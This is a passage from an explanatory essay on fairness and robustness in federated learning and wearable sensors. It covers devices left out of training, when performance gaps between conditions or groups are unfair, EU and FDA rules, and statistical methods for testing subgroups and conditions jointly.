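A good shared starting point can reduce the data a user needs. Li and colleagues tested this on an image-recognition benchmark in which tasks stood in for devices. They trained a starting model to adapt well to a new task in a few steps. After five steps, average accuracy was 79.1%, but it was 94.0% on the best tenth of tasks and only 61.2% on the worst tenth. A q-fair objective raised accuracy on the worst tenth to 62.5%, a gain within the variation between runs. Personalised models can therefore differ considerably in quality even when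 they share a good starting point.

Users with little data can have too little influence on the shared model to be served well, but giving them more weight risks overfitting to their few examples. Li and colleagues found that weighting all devices equally tended to make accuracy more even than q-fair learning did on the training data, but less even on the test data. They suggest that this is because the model overfits to devices with very few examples.

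Personalisation can also exclude people whose devices are too weak to train a model. One alternative is to train several shared models with different values of q and have each device keep the one that works best on its own validation data. Li and colleagues report that this improved performance further. The device only has to run the models, but its user still needs some labelled data.

### Devices left out of training

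An objective meant to protect every client protects only those that take part in training. If a phone never joins, its pₖ is zero, so it contributes nothing to the q-fair objective, whatever weight it is given. The agnostic method considers every mixture of the clients in its data, none of which includes the missing phone.

Yfantidou and colleagues warn that cheap phones are especially likely to be missing from training. *FjORD* (2021) notes that even a phone that can hold the model may train so slowly that the server stops waiting for it. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024) cites a possible reduction in bias as a reason to include slow devices.

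Participation can also be unequal for reasons other than hardware. In *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020), the most active 30% of devices did 81% of the computation under realistic conditions, compared with 54% when every device was equally likely to take part. The main reason was the state of the phones, which determined whether the server could select them. A person who rarely leaves her phone charging could therefore have little influence on the model, even if the phone is a good one. By contrast, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that people who use an app a lot may count for more in training, and that privacy protections can make it difficult to notice when a group gets poor service.

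A model may also work less well on an unusual device, even if that device took part in training. *HeteroSwitch* (2024) trained a shared model on data from several kinds of phone, mostly Samsung Galaxy S9s and S6s. The model worked best on those two, apparently because it had adapted to their hardware and image-processing software.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of leaving weak devices out of training. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) tested this with a model that predicts where a phone's owner will go next. Excluding the least powerful phones left accuracy largely unchanged but lowered the study's measure of fairness between high-, middle- and low-tier devices by 16%. A developer could make the same comparison without knowing anything about the owners, as long as she also tests the model on the phones she excluded.

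## When is a performance gap between conditions unfair to anyone?

Leaving weak phones out of training made a model's performance less even across phone price tiers. If the gap is unfair, it is unfair to the people who own the weak phones, not to the phones. Whether it is unfair depends on facts that a performance test does not measure, such as why people own these phones and how the model's errors affect them.

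### Four people whose sensors fail

A sensor might work badly for four users for different reasons. One has a cheap phone that is too slow to run an app's best model. Another has a tattoo under her watch. A third lives in a concrete building that weakens radio signals. The fourth has dark skin, which can interfere with an optical sensor.

| | Did the user choose it? | Does it track disadvantage? | What can a failure cost? | Who could fix it? |
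|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap phone | Only within a budget | Often, through income | Anything from a wrong step count to a missed fall | The developer, with a smaller model |
| Tattooed wrist | Usually | Not in general | A wrong pulse during exercise | The user, by switching wrists |
| Concrete building | Owners sometimes, tenants rarely | Depends on the town | A fall alarm that reaches nobody | The developer, the landlord or the network |
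| Dark skin | No | Often, through race | An unnoticed shortage of oxygen | The manufacturer |

The tattoo seems the easiest case because she chose it, and many people think a disadvantage is less unfair if it follows from a free choice. But she did not choose a watch that cannot read through it, and she may have had the tattoo long before she bought the watch. It matters more that she could have known tattoos might affect the sensor. Apple, Garmin and Biovotion all name tattoos among the things that affect their sensors, according to a table of manufacturers' statements by Bent and colleagues.

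A warning does much less for the user with dark skin. Bent and colleagues also mention that some manufacturers recommended their devices only for light skin, only for use at rest, or both. Such advice may be honest, but it amounts to telling some customers to buy something else. Garmin described a better compromise. Its sensor may have to work harder on darker skin, which can use slightly more battery power, but the user avoids a wrong reading.

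The harm a failure does depends on what the system is used for, not on the condition in which it fails. Failure behind a thick wall hardly matters in a photo app but matters a great deal in an emergency alarm. Errors that vary with skin tone are trivial in a game that speeds up with the player's pulse, but Yfantidou and colleagues cite evidence that biased oximeters delayed the recognition of low oxygen in Black and Hispanic patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, and may have contributed to ethnic differences in outcomes.

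Dark skin is therefore the clearest case of unfairness, followed by the cheap phone. The building could be judged fair or unfair, and the tattoo is the weakest case. But this ranking can change, because a hospital monitor that failed on tattooed arms would be unfair to a patient who had no other monitor, even if he had chosen to get the tattoo.

### Which groups count?

Many philosophers reserve the word "discrimination" for worse treatment based on a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Race and sex qualify, but thick walls don't, because employers, shopkeepers and judges don't treat people differently because of them. Tattoos come a little closer to qualifying. The usual reason for singling out such groups is that their disadvantages accumulate. A Black patient with a wrong oxygen reading may also have faced discrimination in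 housing and at work, while a bad pulse reading is probably an isolated nuisance for the runner with the tattoo.

Algorithms can also sort people into groups that no society recognises. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions* gives the example of a job applicant who does worse because of the web browser she used. Wachter (2022) explains in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that North American and European law protects such groups only if they map onto an already protected group, which she says is rare in practice. She considers three ways to extend the law and proposes a new theory of harm. She argues that people often can't see or control the trait an algorithm penalises, so in practice it is as fixed as one they were born with.

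The browser case resembles the cheap phone case, but Wachter is concerned with important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and a misread pulse is not such a decision. It would fall within her concern if an insurer used the readings to set premiums. Deciding which groups to protect is harder, because any model serves some group worst if one divides its users finely enough, and a law that protected every such group would make every model unlawful. A limit based on what people can control and how much they stand to lose would still cover the browser case but exclude most gaps between watch models.

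### Equality, priority or enough?

Once we have decided who counts, we still have to decide how well a system must work for them. If it only has to work equally well for all of them, a developer could comply by levelling down, which makes the system worse for the people it served best. Lang, in *Levelling down revisited*, attributes the classic objection to the philosopher Derek Parfit: if inequality is bad in itself, removing it is an improvement in one respect even when nobody gains.

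Suppose a manufacturer can choose between three updates to an oximeter. The invented figures below are the percentages of low-oxygen cases that the oximeter misses in each of two groups, which have the same number of cases.

| Version | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Update A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Update B | 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Update C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

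Update A levels down, harming patients with light skin without helping patients with dark skin, yet its gap is the same as C's.

Some philosophers would replace equality with priority, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Under the strictest form of this view, only the worst-served group counts, so C is best. Under a milder form, B might be better, because moving from B to C would catch two more of every hundred cases in patients with dark skin but miss six more of every hundred in patients with light skin.

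Priority also requires a decision about who is worst off. The people with the highest error may be doing well otherwise, like those with doctorates in the income model. The runner with the tattoo could have the least accurate watch but the highest salary. If "worst off" refers to a person's life as a whole, the owner of the cheap phone may have the stronger claim even when her error is smaller.

Another alternative is to require enough accuracy for everyone. A minimum rate constraint does this in training or testing, for example by requiring the device to detect at least 88% of cases in every group. Updates B and C meet that floor, while A and the current version fail. The developer can't pass by making the device worse for anyone, and has to improve detection in the groups below the floor. Levelling down might occasionally be justified, but then somebody should show who loses, by how much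 and for what purpose, and researchers on fair machine learning rarely measure or report enough to show this.

A performance floor suits conditions well because a manufacturer can test each new phone or building type against the same number, without comparing it with all the others. The floor also keeps attention on the harm itself. A patient whose oxygen is falling is not helped by the fact that the device fails other patients just as often.

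Which updates pass then depends on where the floor is set. With a floor of 90% instead of 88%, only update C would pass. A manufacturer that chooses its own floor could set it at whatever its worst device already achieves. A floor also allows any gap above it, so a detector that catches 99% of falls in one group and 88% in another would pass at 88%.

Whether a performance gap is unfair depends on what is wrong with inequality in that case. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we must explain how inequality can be bad before we can decide where egalitarian principles apply. A fall alarm that works well for one wearer usually takes nothing from another, so fairness may require only a high minimum level of performance for everyone. But suppose a crowded hospital gives its last beds to the patients with the lowest oxygen readings. If its oximeters read slightly too high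 on dark skin, the gap itself harms patients with dark skin by moving them down the queue, even if every reading is within an acceptable tolerance.

### When the context is the injustice

A performance floor and a small gap between conditions are both aims for a system that should work well despite its surroundings. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2025) agree that sensitive attributes are too narrow a basis for fairness, but they object to treating context as noise. They focus on structural injustice, in which institutions, practices and places compound past wrongs even if nobody now intends harm.

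To measure it, they propose looking at social determinants. In their definition, a social determinant has three properties:

- It belongs to a context, such as a neighbourhood or an institution, so many people share the same value.
- It differs between contexts largely because of social forces, such as public investment.
- If it is an average over people, the boundaries of the area do not depend on the characteristics of those people.

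School funding per pupil in a postcode area is one such condition. The postcode is only a label that can stand in for conditions like this. Tang and colleagues point out that one can improve a school's funding but not a postcode.

Phones and tattoos belong to individuals, so neither is a social determinant, although mobile coverage in a district could be. The concrete building might be one too if housing policy put poorer tenants in flats with bad reception. A test across phones, tattoos and buildings would treat all three as the same kind of condition, without identifying which of them a government had helped to create.

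Tang and colleagues illustrate the need for this with about 54,000 breast-screening records from one US healthcare system, which used the same guideline everywhere. White women in the most deprived areas were first screened over three years later, on average, than White women in the least deprived areas. A comparison by race and sex would have missed this gap because both groups were White women. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in a poor region, substituting the rich region's ages at first screening raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7%. They do not claim that structural barriers caused the difference in ages.

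Their census example is less persuasive. Among African American women in California, median income was $38,000 in areas with little deprivation and $18,800 in areas with a lot. But the deprivation index is partly based on income, so part of that difference is there by construction.

They also prove that a correction based only on a sensitive attribute can create a new disadvantage. In their simplified model of college admissions, a quota for an under-represented minority can require non-minority applicants from a poor region to score higher than minority applicants from a rich one. This becomes more likely as the quota grows and as the regions become more equal. The model assumes that race makes no difference to academic preparation within a region, so it leaves out discrimination inside schools.

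Training for robustness can go wrong in a related way. Suppose a model predicts which children will need hospital treatment for asthma, and one district has dirty air because it lies beside a motorway. If the developer trains the model to make similar predictions in every district, it will underestimate the risk to children in the motorway district, and a health service that relies on the predictions will send them too little help.

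### What defenders of robustness can reply

Concrete affects whether a fall alarm gets through, but not whether someone has fallen, so removing the building's effect corrects an error in the sensor. Removing the motorway's effect from the forecast would instead leave out a cause of illness. A developer can respect this difference by using separation instead of independence, because separation allows alarms to be more common where falls are more common.

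A sensor that is less accurate in some places than others can also conceal structural injustice. Suppose falls are twice as common on a badly lit housing estate as in other places, and a detector misses half of the falls there but none elsewhere. The estate will look as safe as everywhere else, so residents who want better lighting need a detector that is robust to conditions in their buildings.

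The reply is weaker when a condition affects both the reading and the person. A cold flat reduces blood flow in the fingers, which makes an oximeter less reliable, and is also bad for the lungs. A model that predicts illness from the oximeter should correct for the effect on the reading but keep the effect on health. No general-purpose penalty on differences between environments can separate the two effects.

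Tang and colleagues want developers to audit context before trying to remove its effects, which is compatible with the case for robustness. A developer who tests in several kinds of building already has to record the building, and could also ask who lives there. Few healthcare AI researchers make such comparisons. Of the 73 studies that Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed, 19% grouped people by socioeconomic factors.

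Tang and colleagues also suggest a measure called social determinant parity, which compares predicted outcomes between areas with, for example, different levels of deprivation. It has the same form as independence, with deprivation replacing the sensitive attribute. It could be useful for identifying gaps to investigate, but training a model to satisfy it would require the same equal predictions that mislead in the asthma example.

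### Discrimination through a device or a postcode

Some of these cases can count as indirect discrimination in law. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people who share such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage and whoever applies the rule cannot justify it. Under European equality law, the rule is justified only if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

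Suppose a city offers a free fall-detection app that runs only on recent phones. The requirement excludes 45% of residents from one ethnic minority and 15% of everyone else. An excluded member of the minority can base a complaint on that difference. The city might answer that old phones are too slow to detect falls safely. That is a legitimate concern, but the defence would probably fail if a smaller model worked on those phones.

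A postcode can have the same effect. Tang and colleagues describe how redlining, a historical practice in American housing, channelled Black households into particular neighbourhoods. A rule that depends on neighbourhood can therefore disadvantage Black people without any mention of race.

These claims still depend on a protected group. A resident from the ethnic majority with an equally old phone is just as excluded from the city's app, but she has no claim based on ethnicity, and equality law does not usually treat poverty as a protected characteristic. A claim based on ethnicity also requires knowing how phone ownership differs between ethnic groups.

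### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act holds systems it classifies as high-risk to separate rules on bias, setting of use and robustness. The table summarises these rules from the European Commission's *Article 10* (text as of 27 July 2026) and *Article 15*.

| Rule | What the provider must do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2) | Look for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them | People, including protected groups |
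| Article 10(3) | Use sufficiently representative data, with statistical properties that suit the people the system is for | Groups |
| Article 10(4) | Take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the purpose requires | Conditions |
| Article 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, keep them consistent over the system's life, and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Conditions |

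A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, addresses both concerns. It states that biased results can amplify discrimination against vulnerable groups and that data should fit the setting.

Article 10(2) lists health and safety separately from discrimination, so its wording might require a provider to look for a bias that endangers people in concrete buildings, even though no equality law protects them as a group. Article 15 alone would not be enough to protect groups. The imaginary detector P, which misses three times as many falls among older people on every device, could be consistent and resilient in Article 15's sense and still have a bias that Article 10 requires its provider to address.

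Neither article sets a maximum gap or a minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy in the instructions, but does not expressly require a separate figure for each group or condition. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness rules, and much will depend on forthcoming standards.

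As of December 2026, none of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, the amendment removed machinery from the high-risk regime but kept medical devices in it. A manufacturer that lawfully sells a device model before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly.

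Many wearables will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The amended definition of a safety component focuses on functions meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the regulation's recitals exclude functions that serve only convenience or assistance. A fall alarm sold as a medical device is much more likely to be covered than a step counter.

The amendment also affects the argument that conditions are easier to study because developers can't collect sensitive data. A new Article 4a replaces Article 10(5) and lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete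 them after use. The article extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

### The US Food and Drug Administration

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of AI-enabled medical devices examine performance across patient subgroups, as well as across clinical sites and the equipment that collects the data. In a separate draft on pulse oximeters, it recommended clinical studies with more participants and a wider range of skin tones. FDA guidance is not binding in itself, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to persuade the agency that its own evidence is good enough.

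## How should a system be tested across conditions and groups together?

A manufacturer that follows the FDA's draft guidance but compares subgroups, sites and equipment one at a time can miss failures that occur only when two factors combine, such as the Fitbit's large errors on darker skin during hard exercise. To catch these failures, it has to test combinations of factors, but each added factor multiplies the number of combinations and leaves fewer people in each.

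### A test plan for a wristband

For the fall-detecting wristband, a joint test could have seven steps:

1. List the conditions and groups from the intended use. If the manufacturer will sell three device models to adults of all ages, the list includes device, age and sex, along with anything else likely to affect the signal, such as a loose strap.
2. Cross them. Three devices, two strap settings, two age groups and two sexes make 24 combinations, or cells.
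3. Decide on the acceptable error in each cell before collecting any data, and on how strong the evidence must be.
4. Keep some people, devices and sites out of training altogether, and test on them. Include new people wearing a new device, because a model may cope with either change alone and fail when both happen at once.
5. Have each volunteer try several conditions in random order, so that practice or tiredness doesn't favour one of them.
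6. Report every cell, with its number of people, number of events and margin of error. Count the readings that the device failed to produce, too.
7. Repeat the test after release, whenever the hardware, the software or the mix of users changes.

No one can test every combination of conditions and groups, so the second step requires judgement. Knowing how the sensor works helps in choosing which combinations to test. Skin tone and exercise should be tested together for an optical sensor, while strap tightness and wrist size matter more for an accelerometer. The report should also name the combinations that the manufacturer left out, or readers may assume that the device passed them.

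Even a modest plan for testing fall detection can be demanding. Recording fifty real falls in each of the 24 cells would mean recording 1,200 falls. At roughly 1,000 days of monitoring per fall, that would take a thousand wearers more than three years. Young volunteers can stage falls on crash mats instead, but this would be dangerous for people of eighty, so much of the evidence about older wearers has to come from real falls after the system is released.

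### Why ten equal conditions look unequal

Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time in each of ten conditions, and a tester collects 50 independent cases in each. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 percentage points. Some conditions will come out above 90% by luck and others below. With ten of them, the expected gap between the best and the worst is about 13 points, although no real difference exists. Collecting 200 cases per condition would only halve it. If the tester also divided people into four groups, with 50 cases in each of the 40 cells, the expected gap would grow to about 18 points.

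Chance also affects a test against a minimum level of performance. With a floor of 85%, each condition has a 12% chance of falling below it, so the detector would appear to fail in at least one of the ten conditions in about 73% of tests. A manufacturer could avoid these false failures by counting a cell as failed only when the evidence is strong, but then it could pass almost any cell by testing very few people in it.

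When a failure would be dangerous, it seems better to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so that a cell passes only if its whole margin of error lies above the floor. If a detector's true accuracy is 90%, a test needs about 300 independent cases in a cell to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that accuracy exceeds 85%. Cells with less data should count as untested.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise fixed limits on the gap between groups, because the same limit applies to a group of ten people as to a group of 10,000. Their test checks whether chance could explain the gap, using a standard formula for large groups and a Bayesian simulation for small ones. They also calculate the smallest group in which a disadvantage could be detected at all. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, for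 example, even a group whose members are all refused must have at least 35 members for the difference to be statistically significant.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns this kind of test into a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If a group's gap is 12 points with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 20, it counts as 4. If the interval is −3 to 27, it counts as zero. This stops a developer from sacrificing accuracy to correct a gap that may not exist. But the score improves as the intervals get wider, so a developer could reach zero by testing very few people. The score should be reported only with the number of people in each cell.

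### Subtracting the noise

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of differences between groups, including the largest gap and the variance. In simulations, all six overstated the true differences. The error was usually larger with more groups, so a system could look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the true differences were the same size. For the same reason, it could look less fair across combinations of device and skin tone than across devices alone.

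The variance is the easiest to correct, because its expected value has a simple form:

variance of measured results = true variance between cells + average sampling variance.

In the ten-condition example, the sampling variance is 4.24², or 18 squared points. If the measured results have a variance of 54, the estimate of the true variance is 54 − 18 = 36, or a standard deviation of 6 points. If the measured variance is 18 or less, the estimate is zero.

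Researchers often calculate a margin of error for this estimate by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result. This needs a further correction. The data already contain noise and each new sample adds more, so researchers have to subtract roughly twice as much as for the estimate itself. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups with no true differences. In 1,000 repetitions, 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero with no correction or a single one, but 99.7% of them did with the double correction.

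They also trained a model to predict high incomes from census records. The smallest of their eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test data. Without a correction, the model's detection rate for high earners appeared to differ significantly by both age and race. With the double correction, the intervals for both differences included zero, but there was too little evidence from the small groups to tell whether the model treated the groups equally.

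### Borrowing strength from other cells

The corrected variance doesn't show which cell has a problem. Small cells are too noisy to judge on their own, and there may be many of them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 hospital records. Of these, 2,689 belong to women and 620 to women over 80, but only six to Hispanic women over 80. Almost half of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex have fewer than 25 records.

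One remedy is pooling, which moves an uncertain result towards the average of all cells. In a method called empirical Bayes,

pooled estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (cell's own result − average),

where τ² is the true variance between cells and σ² is the sampling variance of this cell. Suppose the average accuracy is 90%, τ² is 18 and a cell's measured accuracy is 80%. With 50 cases, σ² is also 18, so the pooled estimate lies halfway, at 85%. With ten cases, σ² is 90 and the estimate is about 88%.

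Herlihy and colleagues propose a regression that can use more information, predicting each cell's performance from separate effects for race, age and sex, plus an adjustment for each combination. A penalty keeps an adjustment at or near zero unless the data support it. The effects could also be for device and skin tone. In their tests on hospital records, the regression, empirical Bayes and a related classical method all gave much more accurate estimates than treating each cell separately, especially for small cells. The regression also provides confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and about as reliable.

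In a safety test, pooling is risky because it makes a failing cell look better than it is. It could hide the failures in the earlier two-by-two example, where errors averaged 10% on each device and in each group. With few cases per cell, the regression would estimate no effect of device or group, shrink the adjustments for combinations, and put all four cells near 10%. A tester should therefore report the raw result beside the pooled one and collect more data wherever the two differ enough to matter.

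### Fifty readings from five people

All these calculations assume independent cases, but readings from the same person tend to resemble each other. If each person contributes m readings with a correlation of ρ between them, N readings carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 50 cases in a cell are ten readings from each of five people, with a correlation of 0.5. They are then worth about nine independent cases, and the standard error rises from 4.2 points to about 10.

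Herlihy and colleagues show that accounting for repeated recordings from the same speaker can change a conclusion. They analysed the word error rates of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. Treating every recording as independent, they found a highly significant interaction between race and gender. When they first averaged the error rates across each speaker's recordings, the separate effects of race and gender remained but the evidence for an interaction disappeared.

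Repeated readings from the same person are less of a problem when each person tries every condition, because a pulse that is hard to detect affects both watches and the effect cancels out. The effect doesn't cancel out in a comparison between skin tones, because each person is in only one group. A study with few people can therefore be informative about devices while telling us almost nothing about group differences. Mixed-effects models can account for repeated readings, as can a bootstrap that resamples people, keeping all of each person's readings together.

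### Datasets that record people and conditions

Public datasets differ in which parts of a joint test they allow. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, scores models that predict the star rating of Amazon reviews by their accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that 90% of reviewers get better results. In a similar test on Yelp reviews, accuracy was 71.5% on average and 56.0% at the 10th percentile. Chance can explain most of this 15.5-point gap, because the test had only 25 reviews per person. Even if the model had been equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile would have been about 60.1%, which is 11.4 points below the average.

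Meta's Casual Conversations is a set of videos of paid participants, labelled for age, gender, skin tone and poor lighting. A tester can use it to check whether dim light harms recognition of darker faces more than lighter ones. The first version came entirely from the United States. *FACET* (2023) describes a set of 32,000 images that are also labelled for light exposure, but annotators judged people's age, gender presentation and skin tone by eye. The same face can look darker in poor light, so errors in the skin tone labels may depend on the lighting being tested.

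Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) comes closest to a full joint test. It is designed to evaluate both fairness and robustness across people, instruments and environments (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, taken with 785 camera models (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, as well as the lighting, weather and scene.

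| Dataset | Information about people | Information about conditions | Main limit for a joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS reviews | Which reviewer wrote each review | Not part of the score | Can't show whether badly served users have anything in common |
| Casual Conversations | Age, gender, skin tone | Lighting | Mostly faces filmed indoors, looking at the camera |
| FACET | Age, gender presentation and skin tone as judged by annotators | Light exposure | Group labels may depend on the light |
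| FHIBE | Self-reported age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone | Camera, lighting, weather, scene, distance | Very few images per combination |

Some datasets with sensitive attributes and several domains do not belong in this table. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), for example, covers photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, which are styles of image rather than conditions in which people use a camera.

FHIBE shows why it helps to record conditions when comparing groups. Person-detection models were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE but for people with lighter skin on FACET. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the variation to other features of the images, such as whether someone was lying down or partly hidden. When most of the body was visible, the accuracy of one widely used detector did not differ significantly by skin tone. In another test, face-verification models were less accurate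 for people who use "she", apparently because their hairstyles varied more between photographs. A developer could make the model robust to changes of hairstyle without collecting more photographs of women.

But even FHIBE is too small to test every combination of group and condition. Its combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone make 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images. Participants supplied about six images each, so a typical group may contain only one or two people. Leaving out ancestry reduces the groups to 92 and raises the median to 42 images, or seven for each of the six lighting conditions if the images were evenly spread. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people, and required stronger evidence the more comparisons they made.

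Participants also used their own cameras. If people in poorer countries tend to have cheaper ones, a performance gap between cameras may partly reflect ancestry or surroundings. Separating the camera's effect from these requires an experiment in which the same people pose for several cameras.

The evidence for phones and wearables is thinner. Yfantidou and colleagues note that researchers in this field typically use small datasets, which they often collect themselves. A small laboratory study like the one by Kostrna and colleagues is probably the closest thing to a crossed test. Flare's results include a comparison of insulin pumps in one dataset and of ethnic groups in another, so they can't show whether a pump works worse for one ethnic group. According to Yfantidou and colleagues, a white paper on the Apple Watch's estimates of cardio fitness did not mention participants' race or give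 separate results for any demographic group.

### What can a tester learn without group labels?

A laboratory can easily loosen a strap or dim a lamp, but to compare groups it needs people's consent to record their ethnicity or health, and it has to recruit enough of them and keep the data safe. For the FHIBE image dataset, Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and about $450,000 for quality checks, legal work and a data platform. The total is roughly $74 for each of the 10,318 images in the final set, excluding the time of the 25 staff who worked on it. Participants can withdraw their images at any time, and Sony undertakes to replace them where possible, so two tests a year apart may not use exactly the same data.

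Such safeguards also limit what outsiders can test. Sony collected participants' height and weight, and asked about disability and pregnancy, but released only summary figures, so outsiders cannot use FHIBE to check whether a model fails disabled people. Hutiri and Hoag add that the project excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, and required a short English test. Because of that test, participants from countries where few people speak English may not be typical of people there.

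A manufacturer needs labels only for the people in its test, not for all its customers. If it can't get even those, it can still measure how much performance varies from person to person. Let V be the variance in true accuracy between people, after subtracting the noise. If a group makes up a share p of them, and its average accuracy differs from everyone else's by G, then

p(1 − p)G² ≤ V,

because the variation between the two groups is only part of the total. Suppose the standard deviation between people is 4 points, so that V is 16. The gap between two halves of the participants, such as men and women, can't exceed 8 points. For a group that makes up a tenth of them, the limit is about 13 points. The tester can repeat this calculation in each condition. If V is small at rest but large during hard exercise, the watch must be failing some people much more than others, and it is worth recruiting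 people to find out who they are. The calculation requires several readings per person, and it can't reveal anything about people who never took part.

Sometimes a tester knows only the probability that someone belongs to a group, estimated, for example, from their surname and postcode. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) warns that using these probabilities in place of real labels can distort the measured gap considerably. It gives a way to estimate the distortion under different assumptions about how accurate the probabilities are and, for some measures, an upper limit on its size. These methods apply only to yes-or-no predictions.

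### When the records are wrong

Even with perfect group labels, a test can go wrong if outcomes are recorded inaccurately. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 recorded falls among 1,000 events, and 2% of the records are wrong. If 20 events recorded as harmless were really falls that the detector also missed, the true detection rate is 90 out of 120, or 75%. If the ten missed falls were not really falls, it is 100%. Two groups with the same measured rate of 90% could therefore have true rates that differ by up to 25 points.

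Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculated such worst cases for 14 standard datasets in fairness research. They considered selection, measurement error in the outcome, and cases where the organisation's own policies affect the outcome, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. Anthis and Veitch also examined the first two.

Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. If up to 5% of outcomes in a census dataset were wrong and 5% of people were missing, a model trained to satisfy equalised odds could have the largest possible equalised-odds gap. These results are limits on the gap rather than estimates of it, and knowing how the errors arise can narrow them considerably.

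Demographic parity was the most robust criterion and predictive parity the most fragile, with equalised odds in between. But its robustness is a poor reason to test a fall detector for demographic parity. In the example with 1,000 events, the alarm rate stays the same however many records are wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the records. The alarm rate also doesn't show whether the device detects falls.

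Errors in the records may also vary between cells. Staff in a care home may notice nearly every fall, while someone who lives alone may forget to report one, which makes the detector look better at home than it is. The chest strap used to check a watch can slip during hard exercise, so the strap's errors are counted as the watch's. A tester should check the reference as well as the device in every condition, for instance by having some participants wear a second heart monitor while they exercise.
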